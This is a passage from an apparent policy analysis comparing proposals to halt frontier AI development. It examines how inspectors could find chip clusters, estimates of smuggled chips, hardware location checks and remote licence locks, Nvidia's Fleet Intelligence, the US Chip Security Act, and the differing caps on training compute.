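Inspectors can't make their job easier by looking only for large data centres, as the table shows. Its times and deadlines come from the MIRI draft. The electricity figures double the draft's 700 watts per H100 to allow for cooling and other equipment, which is roughly the ratio given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* documentation.

| H100-equivalents | Electricity for the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Planned registration | Most useful ways to find it |
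|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records, inspections |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 117 days | Day 100 | Owners' reports, interviews, watching the black market |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 | Owners' reports, payments to owners, sting operations |

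A line at 1,000 chips would be much easier to enforce, but a cluster just below it could reach the forbidden level of training compute in under two weeks. With 16 chips, the same run would take two years, which Scher and colleagues call "somewhat impractical". The 16-chip line also spares hobbyists, since nobody assembles half a million dollars' worth of computing power by accident. The draft's technical body could lower the line to eight chips, though that would make the search even harder.

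Finding a site with 100,000 chips is straightforward. It has its own substation, gives off enough heat to show on thermal images and needs transmission lines that even commercial satellites can see. A state could bury the power lines, but the digging would be slow and visible from above. These sites are also growing, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in a single data centre doubled every seven months after August 2024.

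Intelligence agencies could probably also find sites with around 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they could find sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A hundred chips use no more electricity than a couple of hundred American homes, so the site would not stand out to satellite analysts or the power company. Investigators would have to rely on human sources and records. They could ask server makers such as Dell and Lenovo who bought what, interview the technicians who install cooling systems, or pose as buyers on the black market.

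Individuals could also build an illegal cluster from chips bought one at a time. Under the draft, members need only make "reasonable efforts" to watch such sales and do not have to register every chip. Training spread over many small clusters would weaken any limit on the size of a single cluster, so the draft restricts research into this kind of training.

### Whether the search can keep to its timetable

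Most of the deadlines in the table fall shortly before a cluster of the listed size could finish a forbidden run. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need 12 days and should be under monitoring by Day 10. A cluster of 100 would need 117 days and has a deadline of Day 100. But the deadlines can be too late for clusters just below a size cutoff. A site with 9,000 chips is too small for the Day 1 group, so its deadline is Day 10, but it could finish the run in about 31 hours. A cluster of 90 chips would need about 130 days, and inspectors might take two years to find it. Owners would have to declare their clusters much earlier than that, but an owner who intended to break the rules would not do so.

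The timetable also conflicts with the treaty text. Article V gives members 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but the smallest will take two years, according to the appendix. An honest government would probably miss the legal deadline, and other members could not easily tell it from one that was hiding chips. Scher and colleagues mention staged legal deadlines as an alternative, starting with the largest sites, but object that a slower process gives states more time to set up secret data centres. That concern is fair, but the 120-day deadline would do little to prevent this if every government missed it.

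After registration, the draft allows for routine checks using resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If these checks could not show that a site was obeying the rules, its operator would have to switch the chips off. Military sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which already works on a similar scale, monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras.

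A government that hides its own chips is much harder to catch than a private owner, because inspectors can no longer rely on its police and sales records. Foreign inspectors would look for unexplained power use and visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which draw enough electricity to disguise a large data centre. They would also depend on informers. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret project needs many workers, and that some will talk if they believe superintelligence could kill everyone. This is plausible for a project that needs hundreds of builders and engineers, but much less so for a few racks of chips in a military building.

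### What the other halt proposals would track

The example of a halt in Aguirre's *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* focuses less on where chips are than on what they compute. American companies would have about a year to begin registering every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Holders of AI hardware would report its total computation to an American agency, and later also to an international one. Clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, would need stricter verification, including regular permission to keep computing.

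His cluster threshold is about 60 times as high as MIRI's because his limit on training, 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times as high. A cluster at his threshold, running at half capacity, would need about 63 years to reach that limit. So he can ignore small clusters, and his inspectors would mostly deal with sites that are fairly easy to find. The drawback is that he permits much larger models. His scheme also has no equivalent of MIRI's search for undeclared chips, and its reports of total computation cover only declared hardware.

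Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a chip registry, so they face the same difficulty with small clusters. *A Narrow Path* would set up international institutions only in Phase 1, and until then each government would have to trust the others' records or check them by spying.

### How many chips are missing

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to 8 January 2026 and adds that the chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch's smuggling report from April implies a higher figure, about 22 million at the end of 2025. These estimates are rough. Epoch AI says the high end of most of its ranges for chip sales is about twice the low end.

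The stock has grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that rate held throughout 2026, the stock would reach about 40 million by December starting from the lower figure, or about 60 million from the higher one.

The owners of most of these chips are easy to identify. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63 percent in early 2024. An American official could compile most of a world register from these five companies' records, but it would have missed the roughly 6 million H100-equivalents that others held at the end of 2025.

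Researchers without legal powers or spies have already located a good share of the world's AI computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data to identify more than 500 systems, which made up 10 to 20 percent of the total. By September 2026, the public map in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* collection covered an estimated 44 percent, at just 86 sites. A government should be able to locate much more within its own borders, but capacity in China is harder to locate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because the data are limited.

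Public data also overrepresents large sites. This matters because Scher and colleagues based their forecast of the search on the data in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They expect inspectors to register most chips quickly but to take longer to register most clusters. The forecast for chips seems likely to hold because a few companies own most of the compute. The number of clusters with only a few dozen chips is much less certain.

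Other chips have been deliberately hidden. In its 2025 paper, CNAS judged that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine American attempts to restrict China's access to advanced AI. Its researchers estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90 percent range from 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI, which reports both figures, estimates 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

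Epoch estimated this number in two ways. For the first estimate, it added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and allowed for false or exaggerated claims. It then assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of all diversion, though the true share could be from 10 to 80 percent. This gave 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gave 700,000.

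The three estimates support each other less than they appear to, since ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch took part of its second method from CNAS. Epoch's first method is more independent, but two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of its alleged total. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. No one has proved that the other 50,000 went to China. The case shows that the stock-taking Hendrycks and colleagues propose can reveal a large gap, although only after the chips have gone.

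The natural test of the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues is how many high-end chips are in unknown locations. If Epoch's central estimate is right, American officials had lost track of at least 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Although this is only about 3 percent of the world's stock, it would be enough for 66 clusters of 10,000 chips.

But China may be able to find smuggled chips that the United States cannot. Many of them are probably in the data centres of ordinary Chinese companies. Selling them is legal in China, so their owners have little to fear from their own government. If China joined an agreement and offered to pay for relocation, owners might register a large part of the missing stock with it within months. Without China, the United States would have to assume that none of these chips could be recovered.

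The missing chips also become less useful with age. AI chips are typically used for only a few years, and if inspectors controlled every factory, smugglers could not replace those that failed or became obsolete. Repair shops would slow this decline, so Scher and colleagues want investigators to watch them too. More efficient training methods would also make the surviving chips more useful. Still, the missing chips would be most dangerous in the first few years of a halt. After that, the danger would depend mainly on whether any factory had escaped inspection.

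## Building location checks and remote locks into chips

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they can't be sure the chips stay there between visits. Security features inside the chips could cover that time. Some would make a chip report its location and condition, and others would stop it from working without permission. Engineers can add many of these features through firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, so manufacturers don't always have to redesign the chip.

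### Chips that report on themselves

A manufacturer can store a secret number, called a private key, in each chip so that recipients can verify that the chip's reports are genuine. The chip signs its messages with the key, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without the key. The key must stay inside the chip, because an owner who copied it could use another computer to impersonate the chip.

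To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server times the reply. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away by fibre. Servers in several cities can narrow down the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer, because the signal cannot travel faster than light.

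Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to tell which country it is in. Suppose a company registers a chip in Singapore and ships it to Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away. A signal from a server in Singapore would then take at least 26 milliseconds to reach the chip and return by fibre, but could take only one or two if the chip were still in Singapore.

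The method works less well near borders, and it cannot identify a building. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is good enough for an export official checking whether a chip has gone to China, but not for an inspector confirming that it is still in a particular data centre.

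Remote attestation lets an authority check a chip's condition from a distance. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware, signs it and sends it to the authority, which compares it with the fingerprints of approved versions. If someone has installed firmware that skips the location check, the fingerprint will not match. The chapter *How to not build AGI* in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* extends the idea to whole training runs. Developers would produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute that went into a model. In principle, a regulator could then check the size of a run without seeing the developer's data.

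### Chips that need permission

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips should need regular permission to keep working. An authority would sign a licence that named the chip and an expiry date, and the chip would shut down if no new licence arrived in time. They compare this to remotely deactivating a lost iPhone. A smuggler can stop a chip from reporting its location by disconnecting it from the internet, but the chip would still shut down when its licence expired.

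The longer a licence lasts, the less it limits training. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. Someone who seized such a cluster at the start of a 30-day licence could complete about 25 runs of that size before the chips locked. Licences that lasted a few hours would prevent this, but a breakdown at the licensing office could then shut down compliant data centres the same day.

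Aguirre would meter use instead of setting fixed dates. A regulator would license a certain amount of training or inference, measured in hours, FLOP or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Once the allowance ran out, the chip would need a new one, and the regulator could turn a model off by withholding it.

However, a meter on each chip does not measure what the chips do together. Even with an allowance of 10²⁰ FLOP each, which an H100 would use up in 28 hours, 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The regulator would have to add up the allowances of all the chips in a cluster, or control which chips can work together.

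Hendrycks and colleagues propose lists of approved connections for that purpose, as does Aguirre. Each chip would exchange data only with the chips on its list. If 16 chips listed only one another, they could not join a larger cluster through those connections. Developers might still divide a training run among many small groups that exchanged results less often over slower links, so the lists would make large runs harder without ruling them out. Aguirre would also use short lists to limit how fast a model can run, since the fastest inference needs many chips working together.

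Chips could also have separate modes for training and inference, with the training mode locked unless the owner has authorisation. Inference only passes data forward through the network. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight, and the chips then have to share those changes. A lock could in principle block these extra steps. But during post-training, the model often generates many answers before its weights are updated, so much of the work looks like inference. Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify which functions the lock would block.

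Manufacturers could also protect chips physically by adding tamper-evident seals and accelerometers at the end of production. A chip that detected tampering or unexpected movement could shut down or alert the authorities. Unlike the other features, these need new parts, so a firmware update cannot add them to chips already in use.

### How much each proposal relies on them

Hendrycks and colleagues see these features as a supplement to export controls. They consider firmware for location checks a well-defined engineering problem, but enforcing export rules an open-ended one that engineering alone cannot solve. Chips like the H100 already have secure areas that protect corporate data, and firmware could adapt these for national security. They also expect coverage to grow as owners replace old chips with more secure ones.

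That expectation is reasonable while the industry is growing quickly. If the world's AI compute kept tripling every year and every new chip had the features, chips with them would provide eight-ninths of that compute after two years. If a halt limited production to replacements, that share would grow only as fast as the old chips wore out.

Aguirre's plan depends on the features much more. Laws would set the limits, and the chips' terms of use and built-in controls would help enforce them. Keep the Future Human presents this as less intrusive than it sounds, because only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate. He points out that phones already block unapproved operating systems and that makers of data-centre processors lock and unlock some capabilities remotely. He thinks the relevant AI chips have the hardware for a first version of the scheme. Companies would begin with good-faith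 estimates of their compute and eventually attach a cryptographically attested compute total to every model output.

Aguirre's plan is attractive because it would need few inspectors. But it doesn't include a search for undeclared chips, so it would have fewer safeguards left if someone defeated the controls.

Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. They argue that nobody can verify how a chip is used without knowing where it is, and that its owner can decline a firmware update. Secure features would come later, allowing fewer inspections and a wider range of permitted uses.

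This order makes more sense than Aguirre's for existing chips. A location check will not find the several hundred thousand smuggled chips that Epoch AI believes are in China, because their owners have no reason to install it. The case for it is weaker for future chips, because a factory can ship them with a licence requirement already active.

### How long development might take

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, estimates how long the features would take to develop. Scher and colleagues use its figures for a skilled but cautious adversary, meaning a capable state that might secretly try to break the features but would suffer serious consequences if caught. Features robust against such a state would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions that might still be workable could be ready in months.

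The features would then have to be built into new chips or added to old ones. Aarne and his co-authors think producing new, secure chips might take another four years. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting old chips could take one or two years if inspectors were already tracking them. Adding the stages together gives three to seven years for retrofitting and six to nine for new chips.

In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since the CNAS report, so they still expected development to take two to five years. Robust monitoring without inspectors would therefore arrive in late 2028 at the earliest. That would be useful in a 20-year halt, but probably too late if the decisive period lasts a year or two, as Aschenbrenner expects.

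### What Nvidia has built

Nvidia has since released a weaker version. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an optional location check that Nvidia demonstrated privately in 2025, before the release. The software estimated a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips and was considering support for two older generations, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Ampere.

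In May 2026, NVIDIA (2026) introduced the software, Fleet Intelligence, as a way for data-centre operators to monitor and optimise large numbers of chips. Its location check uses a digital certificate that Nvidia builds into each data-centre chip during manufacture. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, which cites the technology site The Register, the software collects data on power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs it with the chip's certificate and sends it to Nvidia's verification servers. Nvidia and American export officials can then compare the result with the site named in the export licence.

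Nvidia's monitoring software cannot disable a chip or change how it behaves. When installation was optional, Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could refuse to install it. That was a fair criticism, but Nvidia has since changed the installation rule for some customers.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that AI cloud providers outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence if they rent out its chips. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was to answer questions from three House committees the next day. The rule targets businesses like Megaspeed, the Singapore company at which Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of its chips.

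Requiring every chip to run the software and report also gives Nvidia grounds to inspect when a report is missing. When installation is voluntary, an operator may have many innocent reasons for not reporting. Nvidia says it will carry out physical checks after delivery, but it has not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It has not given a start date either. Without a remote lock, its main sanction would presumably be to stop supplying the customer.

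Coverage is still small. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 chips. Even if each were worth four H100s, they would provide only about 1 percent of the world's AI compute under the lower projection for December 2026, which is 40 million H100-equivalents. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that cryptographic attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, and that the number of chips covered doesn't measure how well the system prevents diversion.

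| Feature | Hendrycks and colleagues | Aguirre | Fleet Intelligence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Chip reports it and can shut down in a forbidden area | Chip has a known location and can shut down depending on where it is | Approximate location only |
| Attestation | Proof that nobody has tampered with the chip | Proof of the code, data and compute behind a model | Checks on components and configuration, for the two newest generations |
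| Permission to run | Periodic licences | Allowances of time, FLOP or tokens | None needed |
| Connections | Approved chips only | Approved chips only | No restriction |
| Type and speed of use | Separate modes for training and inference | Speed limit on inference | Measurement without restriction |

The judgment that little had changed is out of date for location checks and attestation, which Nvidia now offers commercially. It still seems right for the robust features that would let Scher and colleagues' proposal rely less on inspectors.

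A location check also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing time in Malaysia without importing any hardware. The US Commerce Department introduced new rules on such remote access on 19 November 2026, and Nvidia says it will apply them worldwide. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the rules particularly affect businesses in Malaysia and Singapore.

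### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks mandatory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, soon after prosecutors charged three people in the Supermicro case. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill's main provisions would require the Commerce Department to mandate location verification for advanced AI chips and study further safeguards, and require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion.

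A chipmaker might be able to comply with the Act without adding any new feature to its chips. Companies could verify locations through facility inspections, their own attestations or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* explains that the committee's version does not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote shut-off, and that it accepts existing business practices as security mechanisms. The Commerce Secretary could also waive some of the rules to protect American competitiveness.

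By late 2026, the Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law was as part of the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that the full House had passed its version by mid-October and that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The Senate version contains the Act.

Hakeem Jeffries, who is poised to become Speaker in January, said in November that he would work to keep the Senate's chip provisions in the final text. The Trump administration had discussed the provisions with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). But in mid-November Congress still had to negotiate the final text, and according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), disputes over military spending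 and Iran made the bill's future uncertain.

### Cost and lost customers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's technical staff told him in private that they could of course do it. Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. However, Nvidia's decision to impose location checks on its own customers suggests he is right about basic location checks. It also weakens the cost objection, since Fleet Intelligence is free and runs on chips that customers already own. Features that can resist a state would probably cost much more to develop.

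A more serious objection is that buyers may turn to chips without American controls. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a writer recalls voting in Congress in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He fears that the Chip Security Act and two other export bills will help Chinese chipmakers in the same way. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

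The satellite example is a useful warning, but the Huawei figures don't show that location checks drive customers away. The shipments were within China, where American export controls already limited what Nvidia could sell, and the Act had not become law.

GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis told congressional leaders in June that better verification would increase sales by speeding up export approvals and opening new markets. They acknowledged that they develop the tracking technology and would profit from it, as Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026) reported, citing NBC. Customers waiting for an export licence might well accept a location check to get their chips sooner, but those that can already buy freely have less reason to.

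### Who controls the lock

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a back door into Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. Fleet Intelligence partly supports the denial, because customers install the software themselves and can inspect its code, and it cannot switch off a chip.

Nvidia could not give the same assurance about a chip that needed licences, because withholding a licence is meant to switch the chip off. Aguirre replies that the authorities could collect only basic data on how chips are running, with no access to models or training data, and could publish the software. These measures would address much of the privacy objection, but they wouldn't prevent abuse. A government could refuse licences to a political opponent's company or use them as leverage in a trade dispute. Anyone who stole the licensing key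 could unlock smuggled chips around the world.

Rival governments could share control so that neither had to trust the other with the key. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as one way to make their standoff more stable, but a joint switch could work in two ways. If a shutdown required both governments' agreement, a government that was cheating could refuse, so the switch would be nearly useless for enforcing a halt on the United States or China. If chips instead needed both governments' signatures to run, either government could shut down the other's data centres at any time. That would work better for a halt, but each country would have to let its main rival turn off an important part of its economy.

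### Chips in the hands of a state

A terrorist group that buys smuggled chips probably lacks the equipment to defeat their security, so licences could be quite effective against it. A state is much harder to stop because it can study the chips in its own laboratories for years, and its engineers may learn how to break the protection on all of them by breaking it on one.

The estimate of two to five years assumes that the state fears being caught. A government that openly left an agreement would no longer have that fear, and could order its engineers to remove as many restrictions as possible. Security features might slow it down, but they are not a reliable way to stop it.

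Nvidia's features also don't cover chips made by other companies. A halt that depended on chip security would need equivalent features in Huawei's chips, and American experts would have to examine Huawei's designs to make sure there was no secret way around those features. China would want the same access to Nvidia's designs, which are among the industry's most valuable trade secrets.

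## Setting a limit on training compute

Inspectors need to know which computations to stop as well as where the chips are. Four of the six documents set the limit as a number of FLOP, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that a 10²⁵ FLOP run cost about $10 million and a 10²⁶ FLOP run $104 million, including an extra 50% for bugs and failed attempts. At those rates, the lowest cap would stop runs that cost more than about $1 million, and the highest would stop only those above $1 billion. Price changes since March 2024, when Clark made these estimates, affect the dollar figures but not the thousandfold ratio between the caps.

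### The caps side by side

The table below shows the limits in each document. The figures for *A Narrow Path* and the Pause Button paper come from a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. The GPT-4 column uses the estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Aguirre cites.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Cap relative to GPT-4 | Approval, licence or registration above | Limits on hardware and speed |
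|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training of older models | One-twentieth | 10²² FLOP (approval) | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Half | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 50 times | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s; ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 50 times | 10²⁵ FLOP (registration) | Inference forbidden above 10²⁰ FLOP/s; stricter checks on clusters above 10¹⁸ |
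| Hendrycks and colleagues | No cap | – | – | – |
| Aschenbrenner | No cap | – | – | – |

Hendrycks and colleagues set no cap on training compute, which is consistent with their rejection of a voluntary moratorium. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to train the largest models first, and a cap would defeat his purpose.

The Pause Button paper doesn't clearly propose 10²⁵ FLOP as a limit. In their discussion of thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention the figure only as an example of those that regulatory proposals cite for triggering closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as the threshold for a ban, and Koopmanschap, who helped write both papers, presumably knows what he and his co-authors meant. But the Pause Button paper is mostly about how to enforce a limit, and a government could use most of its mechanisms with a different number.

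*A Narrow Path* is stricter than its training cap suggests, because it also limits how fast a computing cluster can run. It requires a licence for clusters from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) and bans them from 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s). Amazon's cloud business had announced clusters twice that size by early 2024. A cluster running at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so it would take a little over three years to reach the training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. For developers who want to finish training sooner than that, the speed limit matters more than the cap, unless someone finds a way to train across several clusters at once.

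### Why the caps differ a thousandfold

Aguirre and Scher's team both want to keep humanity from building superintelligence, but one cap is a thousand times as high as the other. Known models help put these caps in context. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are the same kind of estimate as the rest. Epoch AI made the estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10²⁴ cap | Share of the 10²⁷ cap |
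|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 | 2% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 50% |

All of these models used more training compute than MIRI's cap allows, but less than Aguirre's. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. There are no reliable public estimates of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them has passed 10²⁷ FLOP.

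MIRI's cap is low mainly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues therefore chose a level at which models trained with 2025 methods did not seem dangerous, and left a margin for better methods. They think a cap that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They call their numbers guesses that need further study.

Companies have already trained models with hundreds of times more compute than the 10²⁴ FLOP cap without causing a catastrophe, which is a natural objection to the cap. This is good evidence about those models but much weaker evidence about the next ones, and the cap has to be in place before anyone trains them. It is also weak evidence about how capable a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP will be by the time governments sign a treaty.

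Arms treaties offer some precedent for MIRI's proposal to cap training compute below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required its members to scrap dozens of large warships. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and a numerical limit like this leaves less room for argument than a ban on "dangerous" tests would. But both limits were easier to check from outside than a compute cap would be. A training run above the limit looks much like a permitted one from outside the building, while battleships are large and visible and seismographs can detect a nuclear test from another continent.

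Aguirre presents 10²⁷ FLOP as an example, and his cap has a narrower purpose because Keep the Future Human also sorts models into risk tiers by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer of a model that was strong in all three would need approval of a safety and security plan before training, and could release the model only with a safety case "guaranteeing bounded risk". Nobody can currently justify that guarantee for a highly capable general system, so if regulators applied the rule as written, it would stop much of what MIRI's lower cap is meant to stop.

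Regulators would have to apply Aguirre's tiers before they knew which one a model belonged to. A developer can estimate training FLOP in advance with reasonable accuracy, but may discover only after training that a model can carry out long tasks without supervision. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow a model trained with twice as much compute as Grok 4. That seems too high for someone who thinks the danger may be close, as Aguirre does. His scheme does let an international agency lower the cap, and the agency would probably need to do so early.

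In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) recommended a moratorium on AI development above 10²⁴ FLOP, with an exception for a single secure international laboratory. They pointed out that the vast majority of AI development used far less. GPT-4 had already used about 20 times the proposed limit. A year later, *A Narrow Path*, with Miotti as lead author, proposed banning training above 10²⁷ FLOP, well above GPT-4's level. Below that, it relied on licences, the speed limit and bans on particular abilities.

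*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the trade-off in choosing a threshold. A threshold above the largest existing models allows new capabilities that are hard to predict. A threshold at their level may already allow dangerous capabilities, and one below it is the most cautious but may burden harmless work. Which of these drawbacks is worse depends mostly on how likely one thinks the next large model is to be the disastrous one, so the two camps could agree on every technical question and still propose thresholds a thousandfold apart.

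### What counts towards the limit

A cap also needs rules for adding up the compute, and Aguirre covers these more thoroughly than MIRI. He counts every computation that could have changed the finished model, including those used to prepare its data. If a developer fine-tunes an existing model, the original training counts too. The same applies to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a company uses a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP to write training data for a new model, which it then trains with 10²³ FLOP. The new model counts as slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP, because it benefits from the larger run.

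Scher and colleagues count only the operations in the training run, whether it is pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results). The distilled model in the example would then count as 10²³ FLOP. It would still need approval, and the reviewers would see that its data came from a larger model. But a distilled model trained with less than 10²² FLOP would need no approval. Aguirre's rule would close this gap in principle, although inspectors might find it hard to prove where the training text came from.

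Aguirre's method also has a gap, because it does not count discarded runs when a developer trains several models and a human keeps only the best. Excluding them is sensible for failed experiments, but it lets a rich company gain some extra performance by training 20 models near the limit and choosing one.

Scher and colleagues set a separate limit for models that already exist when the agreement starts, because the weights of many of them are already public. Governments cannot stop people from using these models, but could perhaps stop anyone from improving them much. They ignore the original training and cap each further run at 10²³ FLOP, which is about 3 percent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and 0.02 percent of the figure for Grok 4. The draft has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Inspectors could refuse to approve a tenth run of that size, but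 it would be better to write such a rule into the treaty.

### Getting a run approved

Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft allows training with permission. Suppose a French company wants to train a model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s about three and a half days. If France were a member, the run would go through six steps, the first five under Article IV and the last under Article XIII:

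1. France reports the planned run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the compute.
2. The agency's staff review the code and data at the data centre or through a secure system. The system logs what they open and guards against copying. If they can't see enough, the agency can refuse the run.
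3. The agency agrees on a set of small changes that the company may make during training. The company has to report each one when it makes it.
4. American and Chinese inspectors go to the data centre and check that the code uses only techniques on the agency's approved list. The company needs written approval from both countries' inspectors, and either side can demand changes.
5. While the model trains, the agency can ask for copies of it at intermediate stages. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause, either of this run or of every run of the same type.
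6. The agency may test the finished model and use the results to decide whether the limits are still low enough.

The last two steps make the middle band useful to the regulator as well as the developer. If models trained with 10²³ FLOP start doing things that used to take 10²⁴, the regulator may notice. It would have no such warning if it banned all training above 10²² FLOP or left all training below 10²⁴ unregulated.

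The list of approved techniques reverses the usual burden of proof. A company that invents a better training method cannot use it in this band until the agency approves it, even if the method is harmless. This requirement follows from the draft's restrictions on research, since an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research.

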